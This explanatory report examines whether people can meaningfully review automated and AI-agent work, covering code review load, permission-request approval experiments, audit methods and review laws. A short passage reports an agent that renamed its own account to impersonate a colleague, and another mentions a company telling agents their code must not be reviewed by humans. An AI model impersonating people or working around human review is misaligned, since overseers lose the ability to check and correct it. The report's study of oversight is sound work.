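Even a reviewer with real authority may feel less responsible for a decision when she can point to a machine's recommendation. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. In marginal cases, recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40%. The judges may have expected less blame for a mistake if the algorithm had recommended the same decision, though the study doesn't prove that this was their motive. If it was, requiring a reviewer to sign a decision may not be enough to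 make her feel fully responsible for it.

People may also accept automated decisions more readily if someone can change them. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people online to choose between recommendations from an algorithm and an equally accurate person. They chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and were seven percentage points more likely to choose it when they could adjust its recommendations. But they were less likely to adjust the least accurate recommendations, and being able to make adjustments made their final decisions less accurate.

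## Can people keep up with reviewing the work of AI agents?

The amount of code written with AI's help is growing faster than the attention people give it. An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps, such as finding a bug, editing files and running tests. It creates two queues for people to review. The first holds finished work, usually a proposed code change (a "pull request") that someone must approve before it joins the shared code. The second holds requests for permission during a task, for example to delete a file.

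A reviewer can leave a finished change for hours and then see all of it at once. But a permission request stops the agent until someone answers, and that person sees only one command without knowing what it will lead to.

### How fast can people read code?

Code review used to be slower. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes how it developed from "inspections", meetings in which people with set roles went through the code together. The best-known advice on speed comes from Cohen's study of about 2,500 reviews at Cisco, published in 2006 by a company that sold review software. Cohen recommended reading no more than a few hundred lines an hour, because faster reviewers found fewer defects per line.

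That study counted the defects reviewers found, not those they missed. It also didn't assign reviewers a speed, so some quick reviews may have found little because the code was simple. The advice is still useful for estimating review time. At 400 lines an hour, a reviewer has nine seconds per line, and a 1,500-line change takes nearly four hours.

### Larger changes, longer waits and more bugs

Faros, a company that sells software for tracking engineering work, has published two sets of measurements. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) summarises the 2025 data, which covered more than 10,000 developers. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) covers 22,000 developers and compares, for each team, the quarters when it used AI least and most.

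| Change with high AI use | 2025 data | 2026 data |
|---|---|---|
| Changes merged | +98% | +16% |
| Average size of a change | +154% | +51% |
| Time in review | +91% | +442% |
| Bugs | +9% | +54% |

The two columns come from different groups of companies, so they don't show a trend. Faros' *AI is making engineers faster. So why does everything feel slower?* gives the exact 2026 figure for review time and also reports that the wait for a first review rose by 157%. Review time probably includes a lot of waiting, as Meta's TimeInReview does, so reviewers may not have spent any longer reading.

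The increase in bugs is also less alarming than it looks. If developers merged 16% more changes and had 54% more bugs, bugs per change rose by about a third. Since each change was 51% larger, bugs per line may have fallen. But incidents per change more than tripled, which larger changes alone can't easily explain. Faros reported only the measures with a statistically significant link to AI use, so the overall effect is probably milder.

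Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, looked for evidence of human attention in open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Over the same period, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for other changes.

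If those figures applied to the same code, reviewers would have written about as many comments as before, or slightly more, spread over nearly three times as much code. We would expect this if reviewers' time stayed roughly fixed, but there are other explanations, such as AI tools removing small mistakes before a person sees the code.

Developers report less careful review. Newman's team surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company and asked those who had worked there or elsewhere before AI wrote code how reviews had changed. Of these, 60% said overly large changes had become more common, while 13% said they had become less common. Similarly, 47% said reviews that were less thorough than they wanted had become more common, while 19% said they had become less common. Only 9% of the people invited took part, and those struggling with reviews may have been more likely to respond.

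Most respondents thought using AI to review code had made their reviews better and faster, but those who used it were no less likely to have trouble keeping up. Heavy workloads may have led them to use it.

Some studies of changes written by agents are more reassuring:

- *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found almost no difference in size between agents' changes and people's, and agents' changes merged slightly faster.
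- *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agents' changes with no review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for people's changes.

These studies compare agents with people, so they wouldn't detect a decline in review that affected both. They also cover a different kind of work from Faros's data, in which agents opened fewer than 1% of changes and people, many of them using AI, opened the rest. Faster merging could mean that agents do easier tasks or that reviewers look less closely.

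Reviewers may be under the most pressure inside AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that its AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code. If engineers spent as many hours on review as in 2024, each line would get an eighth of the time.

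### DataFusion's 500 open changes

Apache DataFusion is an open-source query engine that other software uses to search and analyse data. Lamb (2026), one of its maintainers, reports in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* that the project had about 300 proposed changes open in the summer and 500 by mid-October. The number of people submitting their first change each month more than tripled between June and October.

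Lamb used to give every contributor a proper review, because writing a change took real effort and showed commitment to the project. Now an AI agent can write one from a short prompt. One account submitted 12 changes in under three hours, an average of less than 15 minutes each, and Lamb doubts that anyone had read them closely. Other projects have similar trouble. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey in which 61% of reviewers called low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a problem, including 26% who called them a major one.

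The maintainers decided to match their effort to the author's. They limited outside contributors to three open changes at a time, turned away agents working without meaningful human supervision, and closed submissions whose authors ignored comments or pasted in an agent's reply. Lamb also began asking for revisions much more often. One change shrank from more than 1,200 lines to 191 before merging, which at 400 lines an hour cuts the reading time from more than three hours to under half an hour.

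So DataFusion moved work back to the authors instead of having reviewers read faster. Lamb gives examples of better code but no defect counts, and the number of open changes is still rising.

### How Vercel let an agent merge 58% of changes

Vercel, a web hosting company, took the opposite approach and let some changes merge without human review in one of its largest codebases, which receives more than 400 changes a week. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) reports that before that, people had been approving over half of the changes without a comment, and 18% in under five minutes.

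Vercel set up an AI classifier to read each code change and label its risk. Changes to logins, payments, security, infrastructure or data integrity count as high-risk and need a person's approval. An agent approves low-risk changes, such as styling, tests and documentation. Changes to more than about 100 files, or to certain protected parts of the code, always go to a person. The company first ran the classifier silently, then showed its labels to engineers before letting it replace their approval.

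The average time to merge a change fell from 29 hours to 10.9. Vercel reversed none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review and two of the 513 that people had reviewed. That is encouraging, but two reversals are too few to show that skipping review was safer. If review made no difference, both would still fall in the reviewed group about 19% of the time.

The comparison wasn't randomized either, since engineers could still ask for a review and may have done so for the changes that worried them. Reversals also happen only when someone notices a problem. A security flaw could stay in the code for months, and the classifier labels about 8% of security changes as low-risk.

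Reviewers' workload fell from 13 changes a week to about five. They raised security concerns in 27% of high-risk changes, up from 6%, though the new risk labels may have prompted some of those comments. Even with the extra time, they carelessly approved about 12% of high-risk changes, as before. Only one rollback involved an incident, and it was for a change that the classifier had marked as high-risk and a person had approved.

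Vercel is describing its own practice, and the system uses AI products it sells. Its results are best read as evidence that human review of low-risk changes added little in this codebase.

### What does a 97% approval rate mean?

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, originally asked for approval before every file write and shell command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and warns of "approval fatigue". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the acceptance rate at 97%.

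Experienced users approve fewer actions one by one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* analysed millions of interactions with its models. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, the use of automatic approval rose from about 20% among new users to over 40% among those with at least 750 sessions, and interruptions rose from 5% to about 9%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes the same pattern. Experienced users seem to let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong, although there are also more occasions to interrupt an agent that no longer stops to ask for approval.

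As with the Utah judges, a high approval rate doesn't by itself show inattention, since nearly all the commands may be harmless. Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes. But a plan gives them more to disagree with than a routine command does, so the higher rejection rate for plans doesn't prove that they ignore the commands.

In an experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, and about 5% did when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

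Anthropic doesn't say how often the testers refused harmless commands. If they refused 3%, the share of requests that ordinary users reject, their d′ would have been about 0.9 early on and 0.2, close to chance, after 50 requests. Some of the fall may be because testers who clicked through quickly would have reached 50 requests more often.

An automated check called auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. It missed 116, and the testers caught only six of those. Asking a person to review the commands the check allowed would therefore have raised the catch rate by less than one percentage point.

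The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a developer whose files are at risk, so real users may do better. Anthropic also published the results to justify making auto mode the default. It still recommends that people check an agent's actions themselves when the stakes are high. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that many people stop reading permission requests and that harmless commands alone don't explain the high approval rate.

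Even reading every request carefully might not be enough. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an AI model to trace the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The typical error occurred 18% of the way through a run, long before it became visible. In one run from an earlier study, an agent was supposed to ask a colleague named Alex Turner a question. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited for an answer until the run ended. A reviewer who saw only one later step would have seen an agent waiting for a reply. Reviewing the plan, or the state of the work at a few points, may therefore reveal more than approving each command.

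### Review everything, or set limits?

Some organisations want a person to review every change. Newman's team cites guidelines from Debian, which develops an operating system, and the security organisation OWASP. One argument is that AI often writes code that works but solves the wrong problem, as Lamb has seen at DataFusion. Tests may miss this, and so would Vercel's count of reversals. Review also teaches people how the software works. Bodkin and colleagues argue that approving a change without understanding it is meaningless.

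Others would set limits on what agents can do and have people check selected work. A few go further, like the software company StrongDM, which instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans". The evidence for limits comes mainly from Vercel's reversals and Anthropic's experiment, and both companies have products to sell. Anthropic also found that an automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website. That supports adding AI review, but it doesn't show how many bugs people caught that the AI would have missed.

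The case for limits is stronger for permission requests, where people caught few dangerous commands and an automated check caught far more of the same commands. For code, the evidence better supports skipping human review of minor changes than of important ones. Neither DataFusion nor Vercel has measured how many errors a careful reader would have found in the changes nobody read.

Requiring a person to approve every change doesn't give reviewers more time to read. The median developer in Newman's survey spent 6 to 10 hours a week on reviews. At 400 lines an hour, that is enough time to read 2,400 to 4,000 lines a week, or about two changes of 1,500 lines each. A team that wants people to read everything therefore has to limit how much code it accepts, as DataFusion has begun to do.

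## How can an organisation test fast review, and what can it do instead?

Organisations that don't know their reviewers' catch rate, such as DataFusion and Vercel, can estimate it with four tests. They can look at the spread of review times, compare how often reviewers overturn the machine's decisions with the machine's error rate, have someone decide a sample of cases again, and plant known errors in the queue.

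### Review times and overturns

The easiest place to start is the software's log. The benefits agency could estimate the minimum time needed to review each kind of case and count the approvals that took less. If a reviewer needs at least 87 seconds to reach the evidence in a letter, and 70% of approvals came within 20 seconds, most approvals were made before the reviewer could have seen the evidence. The average review time could hide these fast approvals.

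Longer times don't prove that anyone read the file. Recorded times can rise without the review getting better, for example if a reviewer leaves a case open while doing something else, or a manager disables the "approve" button for the first 90 seconds.

The second test compares how often a reviewer overturns the software with how often the software is wrong. The agency can estimate the error rate by carefully auditing a random sample of cases. If the software is wrong 5% of the time and the reviewer overturns 1% of its outputs, she catches at most one error in five.

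A court issues a default judgment when the person being sued doesn't respond. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 92 requests for such judgments in debt cases in Los Angeles. Six had defects that should have prevented a judgment, but the court rejected none of the 92. With only six defective requests, reviewers who caught a third of such errors would still miss all six about 9% of the time. But the court's attorneys averaged only four minutes per case, enough to read about four of the 55 pages in a typical file.

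*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high overturn rate doesn't necessarily indicate good oversight and recommends reading individual cases as well. A reviewer who knows what rate her manager expects could reach it by overturning cases at random, so the organisation also has to check whether her overturns were right.

An organisation can use appeals to estimate a minimum error rate with little extra work. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) point out in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that when a platform reverses a removal on the original evidence, it concedes that the removal was wrong. In their invented example, a platform reverses 47,000 of a million removals, so a minimum of about 4.7% were wrong, regardless of who chose to appeal. If the platform had set an error limit of 3%, it exceeded that limit unless it made more than 36% of the reversals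 for other reasons, such as goodwill or new evidence.

A low number of reversals proves nothing, and an organisation can lower it by making appeals harder.

### A blind second review

In a blind second review, another person decides the case without seeing the software's proposal or the first reviewer's decision. She needs plenty of time, or she will miss the same errors. Reid and colleagues recommend comparing what reviewers catch under their normal workload with what evaluators find when they have enough time and resources.

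A disagreement doesn't always mean the first reviewer was wrong. In the Los Angeles audit, trained law students spent an average of 14 minutes on each case and still disagreed 12% of the time about whether the documents met the requirements on the date of the last payment. The researchers therefore had three people judge every case and used the majority view.

The easiest way to game this test is to count only glaring mistakes. Managers can also choose second reviewers who depend on them for promotion, or tell the reviewers which decisions came from a favoured colleague.

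### Seeded errors

The agency can also take a case whose correct outcome it knows, attach a wrong proposal and put it in the queue. If a reviewer's true catch rate is $h$, her chance of missing all of $n$ seeded errors is:

$$(1-h)^n$$

A reviewer with a catch rate of 6% would miss all of 50 seeded errors only 4.5% of the time. So if she catches none of 50, her catch rate is probably below about 6%. For $n$ seeded errors with none caught, the 95% upper limit on the catch rate is approximately $3/n$. Lijo also uses this approximation for audits of finished work.

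Fifty seeded errors are enough to show that a reviewer is catching very few errors, but not to measure a good reviewer's catch rate precisely. If the reviewer catches 30 of them, her true catch rate could plausibly be from 46% to 72%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50%, the agency would need nearly 400 seeded errors before the change and as many after it.

The agency should also mix in cases that it knows are correct, to measure the false overturn rate. It should add the errors slowly, because people miss fewer targets when targets are common. Someone who decides 200 cases a day normally meets about ten errors if the software is wrong 5% of the time, so adding 50 in one day would make errors about six times as common. Adding one a day avoids this, but testing a single reviewer on 50 errors then takes ten working weeks. A team of sixteen could review 50 in about three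 days, though the result would measure the team's performance rather than any one person's.

If a reviewer approves an error planted as a test, the software has to stop the decision before it affects anyone. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) specifies this safeguard for tests of people who approve AI agents' actions.

The choice of planted errors affects the result. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems, which caught between 30 and 71 of the errors. Every system missed the same seven, all of them omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. An agency that planted only altered figures might therefore overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch. Reid and colleagues suggest replaying near misses from the organisation's own history, which are more realistic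 but include only the kinds of error that somebody noticed.

Reviewers can game the test by learning to recognise seeded cases and warning each other, and managers can game it by planting easy ones. Ghanem recommends keeping the test cases confidential and replacing them regularly.

### Why quality review failed at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The US Board of Veterans' Appeals hears cases from veterans who dispute decisions about their benefits, mostly for disability. A typical case has thousands of pages of exhibits, and judges had to decide 25 to 30 cases a week, or one every 80 to 96 minutes in a 40-hour week. In 1998 the Board began a quality review programme to measure accuracy and reduce the number of cases sent back by the court that hears appeals from the Board. Staff attorneys checked a random sample of draft decisions. When they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who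 could correct the draft before it went out.

From 2003 to 2016, the Board randomly selected 5 to 10% of drafts for review, which created a natural experiment. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) used data on nearly 600,000 cases from that period and found that review had no appreciable effect on appeals or remands. The estimates were precise, so a lack of data doesn't explain the result.

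The attorneys graded leniently. *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, a SIEPR article by two of the researchers, reports that the attorneys found inadequate reasoning one-sixth as often as the court did in the same decisions. When the attorneys found no errors in a decision and the veteran appealed, the court still sent it back nearly three-quarters of the time.

The Board had a reason to prefer lenient grading, because every error the attorneys recorded lowered the accuracy rate it reported to Congress. Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the programme's failure was "likely by design". The reported rates of 91 to 95% also imply that the attorneys found errors in only 5 to 9% of drafts. Even if judges had corrected all of those errors, most of the decisions that the court later sent back would probably have gone out unchanged.

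A remand doesn't prove that the veteran should have won. GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023) found that about three-quarters of the reasons for remands concerned inadequate explanations, and the Board argues that the standard for an adequate explanation is subjective. But one of the programme's aims was to reduce remands.

GAO found similar problems in the Board's later quality reviews. Reviewers counted only errors that they considered "undebatable" and that most of the team agreed on. In the 2022 financial year they checked 1,779 drafts under the newer appeals process and reported 91.9% accuracy. The margin of error was about 1.5 percentage points, but that doesn't account for the lenient definition of error. The Board also didn't check whether judges had fixed the errors. By June 2024 it required judges to say in writing whether they accepted the feedback.

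### How to spend one day of review time

Once tests show that a fast review isn't working, the organisation has to decide how to use its reviewers' time. Suppose the benefits agency has one reviewer with eight hours, or 28,800 seconds, for 1,440 cases. The software is wrong in 5% of them, or 72. As in the earlier examples, the reviewer has a time floor of 30 seconds and always overturns 2% of correct outputs. With five minutes per case, she catches 80% of errors.

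| Approach | Errors caught | Correct outputs overturned | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 72 |
| 20 seconds for every case | 1 | 27 | 98 |
| Five minutes for 96 random cases | 4 | 2 | 70 |
| Five minutes for the 96 riskiest cases | 19 | 1 | 54 |
| 15 reviewers, five minutes for every case | 58 | 27 | 42 |
| Only 96 cases accepted | 4 | 2 | 3, with 1,344 people waiting |

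The figures are rounded, so not every row adds up exactly.

**Reviewing everything** for 20 seconds is worse than no review here, because she is below her time floor. On a task with a lower floor, it could do better than the random sample. If we ignore false overturns, it corrects more errors than the sample when it catches more than about 5% of them.

**Reviewing a random sample** corrects only about four of the 72 errors, but it lets the agency estimate how often the software is wrong. One day's estimate is rough, since finding four errors is consistent with an error rate anywhere from about 2% to 13%. After 20 days, the range narrows to roughly 4% to 6%. The agency may also notice a recurring mistake. If half the errors came from misreading one type of payslip, repairing the software would prevent 36 errors a day, nine times as many as the reviewer corrects by hand.

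Ghanem predicts that at high volume, limiting what a system may do and auditing a sample of its actions afterwards will catch more errors than approving every action. This prediction still needs testing. The approach best suits actions that an organisation can reverse, because an audit may find an error after the damage is done.

**Risk ranking** catches more errors if the ranking is good. The table's estimate is based on the assumption that errors are five times as common among the 96 highest-ranked cases as in the whole queue. If the ranking were no better than chance, the reviewer would again catch about four errors. The agency also can't estimate how often the software is wrong overall from the riskiest cases alone, and nobody sees the errors in cases that the model ranks as safe. The agency could reserve 24 of the 96 reviews for random cases, but the reviewer would then catch about four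 fewer errors per day.

Software can also point reviewers to a specific suspected error. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated this for SNAP, the American food assistance programme. From October 2027, states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the benefits. Under the simulation's main assumptions, relying on risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as combining them with AI flags.

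The simulation's assumptions favour the flags. Searching one part of a case takes a reviewer ten minutes and finds an error half the time if there is one, while checking a flag takes five minutes and corrects 80% of real errors. The simulation also assumes that four in five flags point to real errors, so correcting an error takes about eight minutes of checking on average. The advantage persisted across a wide range of assumptions, but AI's ability to find SNAP errors this well is largely unproven. AI also can't flag income that an applicant never reported.

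A narrower check can save time without AI. Chohlas-Wood describes a state where experienced caseworkers checked only income, which took them under five minutes per case. The state projected that using three simple rules to choose cases would reduce its payment error rate by about 25%.

**More staff** would prevent the most errors without making anyone wait, but the agency would need 14 extra reviewers to make 30 fewer wrong decisions a day. Most of the remaining errors would come from reviewers overturning correct outputs, so checking the 85 overturned cases again would help.

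**A cap on volume** protects review time by limiting how many cases each reviewer receives. When cases exceed the cap, Reid and colleagues propose that the organisation slow the system down, pause less important AI agents or add reviewers. A software company can often let an agent wait with little harm, but a benefits agency that did so would delay people's income.

A modest slowdown might not help either. Intake would have to fall to about 350 cases a day for this reviewer to reach her break-even time of about 82 seconds per case.

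### AI help with default judgments

An organisation can also make each case quicker to check. Worledge and colleagues built an AI tool for the Los Angeles court that assesses whether a request for a default judgment meets each legal requirement and cites the relevant passages in the file. They tested it on 66 law students, who first had 80 minutes of training. Each student then reviewed 12 cases, with or without the tool, and had up to ten minutes per case. The researchers compared 204 reviews done with the tool to 204 done without it.

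Students with the tool judged 94% of requirements correctly on average, compared with 88% for those without it. They also took about 37 seconds per requirement instead of 49. The tool helped most with facts that students had to search for across several pages, such as the date of the last payment.

The results for whole cases are less impressive. Eleven of the 204 reviews involved a defect that should have prevented a judgment, and students caught eight without the tool and nine with it. The tool more clearly reduced wrong rejections, from 18% of valid cases to 9%. Someone who approved every case would have been right 95% of the time, compared with 90% for students with the tool and 81% for those without it. An invalid judgment can cost a person part of their wages, so the students' rejections would still be useful as flags for a court attorney to check.

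Students without AI caught eight of 11 serious defects, while the court had rejected none of the six requests with such defects in its sample. The students had more time and a checklist, which the court doesn't use as standard. A checklist and a few more minutes might therefore give the court much of what it needs, though the students' many false rejections suggest that they were also more inclined to reject requests.

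The experiment doesn't show whether the court would keep the accuracy gain if it used the saved time to review more cases. The students achieved their higher accuracy while working faster, so reviewing 35% more cases at the same pace should preserve the gain, at least at first. But the court already works much faster than the students did. It spends four minutes on a case with more than a dozen requirements, which is less than 20 seconds for each. Cutting that time by a quarter would leave three minutes per case, a pace the experiment didn't test.

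Worledge and colleagues suggest that a shorter time limit could increase the tool's advantage in catching defects, because unaided reviewers might not finish a thorough check. However, the tool shows its recommendation from the start, and in the alien puzzle experiment, hurried people followed more poor advice when they saw it from the start. The students caught most of the tool's mistakes, but they used it for only one session. The researchers plan a year-long study at the court.

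### Waiting times and priority rules

An organisation also has a reason not to fill all the saved time with new cases. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes software that Facebook used to simulate its moderation queues. In one example, the company considers moving a queue to reviewers in Texas, who have 1,660 hours available.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work | 1,601 | 1,653 |
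| Share of time reviewers are busy | 96.4% | 99.6% |
| Average time from arrival to decision | 189 seconds | 1,343 seconds |

Here, about 3% more work makes items take seven times as long, because it cuts reviewers' spare time from 59 hours to seven. Reviewers need that time to clear the queues that build up when many items arrive at once. In the simplest queueing models, the wait is proportional to $1/(1-u)$, where $u$ is the share of time reviewers are busy, which predicts roughly an eightfold rise. Managers who face such a queue may be tempted to shorten reviews, so leaving some time unscheduled also helps protect review time.

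Priority rules determine who waits. For urgent reports, Makhijani and colleagues tested a formula of this kind:

$$\text{priority} = P(\text{escalation}) + \alpha \times \text{waiting score}$$

The waiting score rises the longer an item waits. If $\alpha$ is small, reviewers first see the items most likely to need escalation, but more of the others miss their deadlines. Raising $\alpha$ reduces missed deadlines but makes the items most likely to need escalation wait longer.

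Facebook also had to decide how to divide reviewers' time between queues. Under a strict ranking, reviewers take items from the most important queue until it is empty, so a queue further down may get no attention. Alternatively, each group of queues can get a fixed share of reviewers' time. In the simulation, strict ranking prevented more harm for the effort when reviewers were scarce. With more reviewers, a 60:40 split did better, because reviewers reached a valuable queue that the strict ranking had placed last.

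## What do laws require about the time a review takes?

Organisations mostly decide how much time to give reviewers. Few laws set a number, though American law limits a reviewer to 100 cervical smears a day. Colorado's new rules treat having enough time as evidence that a person really made the decision. More commonly, as in California and the European Union, the law requires human review without mentioning time.

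| Rule | Reviewer's time | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| US limit on cervical smears | At most 100 slides a day | In force |
| Colorado's rules on automated decisions | "Time reasonably necessary" counts as evidence | 1 January 2027, with enforcement on hold |
| California's privacy rules | Not mentioned | 1 January 2027 |
| California's SB 1120 on medical denials | Not mentioned | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Not mentioned | December 2027 for most systems it covers |

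### How Colorado's presumption works

Colorado's governor signed SB 26-189 on 14 May 2026, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026). The law covers decisions about jobs, housing, education, credit, insurance, health care and public benefits. An organisation has duties only if software "materially influences" such a decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The organisation must then tell people that it uses the software, explain an unfavourable decision within 30 days and let them ask for a human review.

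The state's attorney general adopted detailed rules on 19 November. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter article about recruitment, quotes the adopted text. If software scores, ranks or classifies a person or makes a recommendation about them, and someone at the organisation reviews that output before or while deciding, Colorado presumes that it influenced the decision. The organisation can rebut this with evidence that the person deciding:

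- analysed "substantial information, other than the ADMT output" (ADMT is automated decision-making technology);
- "had the time reasonably necessary" to do so;
- had the authority and expertise for an independent review.

Evidence that the organisation decided against the software's output also helps rebut the presumption. In the rules' example, a hiring manager who interviews candidates and reads their work samples can probably rebut it, even though she saw their AI scores. She can't rebut it if she hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

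The benefits agency might rebut the presumption for some of the 40 files its reviewer opened, but probably not for the 200 she approved in batches at six seconds each.

An agency that can't rebut the presumption has to send the notices and offer the human reviews, but it can keep approving cases in batches. The presumption therefore doesn't oblige it to give reviewers enough time. Some organisations will probably find it cheaper to send the notices and offer the reviews than to hire reviewers.

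### The review that people can request

Under the adopted rules, an organisation must confirm a request for human review within 10 days and finish the review within 45 days, without help from AI. The rules set a maximum wait but no minimum review time, so a surge of requests gives the organisation a reason to shorten each review.

The introduced version of the Colorado General Assembly's SB 26-189, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), defines meaningful review without mentioning time. The reviewer must have training and authority, consider the available relevant primary evidence, and not "default to the system output".

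The Colorado Department of Law's August draft of the rules, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, shows how little time such a review might take. In one example, a shop's software refuses a customer a credit card. The reviewer confirms that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, but doesn't have to look at the underlying evidence. This is reasonable if the score is correct, but the review would not reveal an incorrect score.

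People have a right to a review only as far as it is "commercially reasonable", which in the draft depends partly on the review's cost and on whether qualified reviewers are available. An organisation with too few reviewers could therefore cite the shortage to justify offering less review, but it would have to support this with specific evidence.

### Business objections and the court order

Crenshaw (2026) set out the US Chamber of Commerce's objections to the October draft in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. That draft applied the presumption when the decision matched the software's output. Crenshaw argued that this confuses correlation with causation, because a careful reviewer will often agree with accurate software.

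This is a good objection, but the adopted text, as Staney quotes it, seems to go further. Seeing the output is now enough to trigger the presumption, and disagreeing with the output now counts as evidence in the organisation's favour. That gives organisations a reason to want some overturns, whether or not those overturns are right.

Crenshaw also called the human review rule too prescriptive, saying that the statute requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. That summary omits the duty to consider primary evidence, which the August draft attributes to the statute. This duty probably takes more time than any other requirement on the reviewer.

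Other groups wanted the law to cover less:

- CCIA (2026), which represents technology companies, asked for a higher threshold, closer to California's.
- SIFMA (2026), which represents the securities industry, argued that using software to pick out cases for human review shouldn't count as influence. This makes sense for the cases that people then decide afresh. It is less convincing for the cases that the software sorts away from reviewers, because nobody will look at them.

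Crenshaw also complained about the timing and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the duties. The attorney general had said he would focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw pointed out that this promise isn't binding. Consumer groups including EPIC pressed for stronger rules.

A court order currently prevents Colorado from enforcing the replacement law. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the state's earlier AI law, and in April 2026 the US District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) approved a pause that covers both laws. xAI has 28 days after the rules are finally adopted to ask for an injunction. The state can't penalise or investigate alleged violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on that request, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

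If the adoption on 19 November counts as final, xAI's deadline is 17 December. Violations on 1 January would be punishable only if the court ruled by 17 December, so organisations will almost certainly avoid penalties for the first days of the law. Staney describes the rules as adopted but not yet final, which could push these dates back. Even after the pause, the attorney general must generally give an organisation 60 days to fix a problem before suing.

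### California's three rules

California's privacy regulations apply when software replaces or "substantially replaces" a human decision. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that software does this when it decides without "human involvement". To count as human involvement, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The regulations cover only businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million.

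A business whose reviewers meet California's test is outside the state's rules on automated decisions, so, as in Colorado, it benefits from describing its reviews as real. The test doesn't list time as a factor, but a reviewer with six seconds can't analyse much other information.

Under SB 1120, which took effect in 2025, only a doctor or another qualified health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. Signing denials in batches without patient records, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did with PxDx, would be hard to reconcile with this requirement. The law sets no minimum review time.

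In 2025, the governor vetoed a bill that would have required a person to gather and review other evidence when an employer relied mainly on software to discipline or dismiss a worker. A 2026 bill, SB 947, covers the same subject.

### Europe and the UK

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment or public benefits, to design them so that people can oversee them. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias and override an output. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to give them training, authority and "necessary support". The Act doesn't specify that "support" includes time, but a regulator could read it that way.

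The EU AI Act sets no minimum review time. It does require two people to separately verify most matches from remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, but it doesn't say how long each person must spend. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the Act's high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

EU data protection law restricts important decisions based "solely" on automated processing. European data protection authorities say that a token gesture by a person doesn't exempt a decision from this restriction. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The Dutch authority has warned that time pressure can affect the result, and the European Data Protection Supervisor's checklist covers operators' average reaction time, but neither sets a minimum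 review time.

The UK's test is whether a decision had "meaningful human involvement". The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, says that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its outputs. This pushes organisations to keep evidence of those assessments, but again sets no figure for review time or workload.

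Courts can find a review inadequate without timing it. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that the company hadn't shown their involvement to be much more than symbolic.

### Could a regulator prove that a review was too fast?

In extreme cases, a regulator could use review times to prove that a reviewer didn't do what the law requires. If the law requires her to consider a patient's history, and the log shows 1.2 seconds between opening a case and denying it, she can't have considered the history in that time. The regulator would still have to rule out innocent explanations, such as an earlier reading of the same file.

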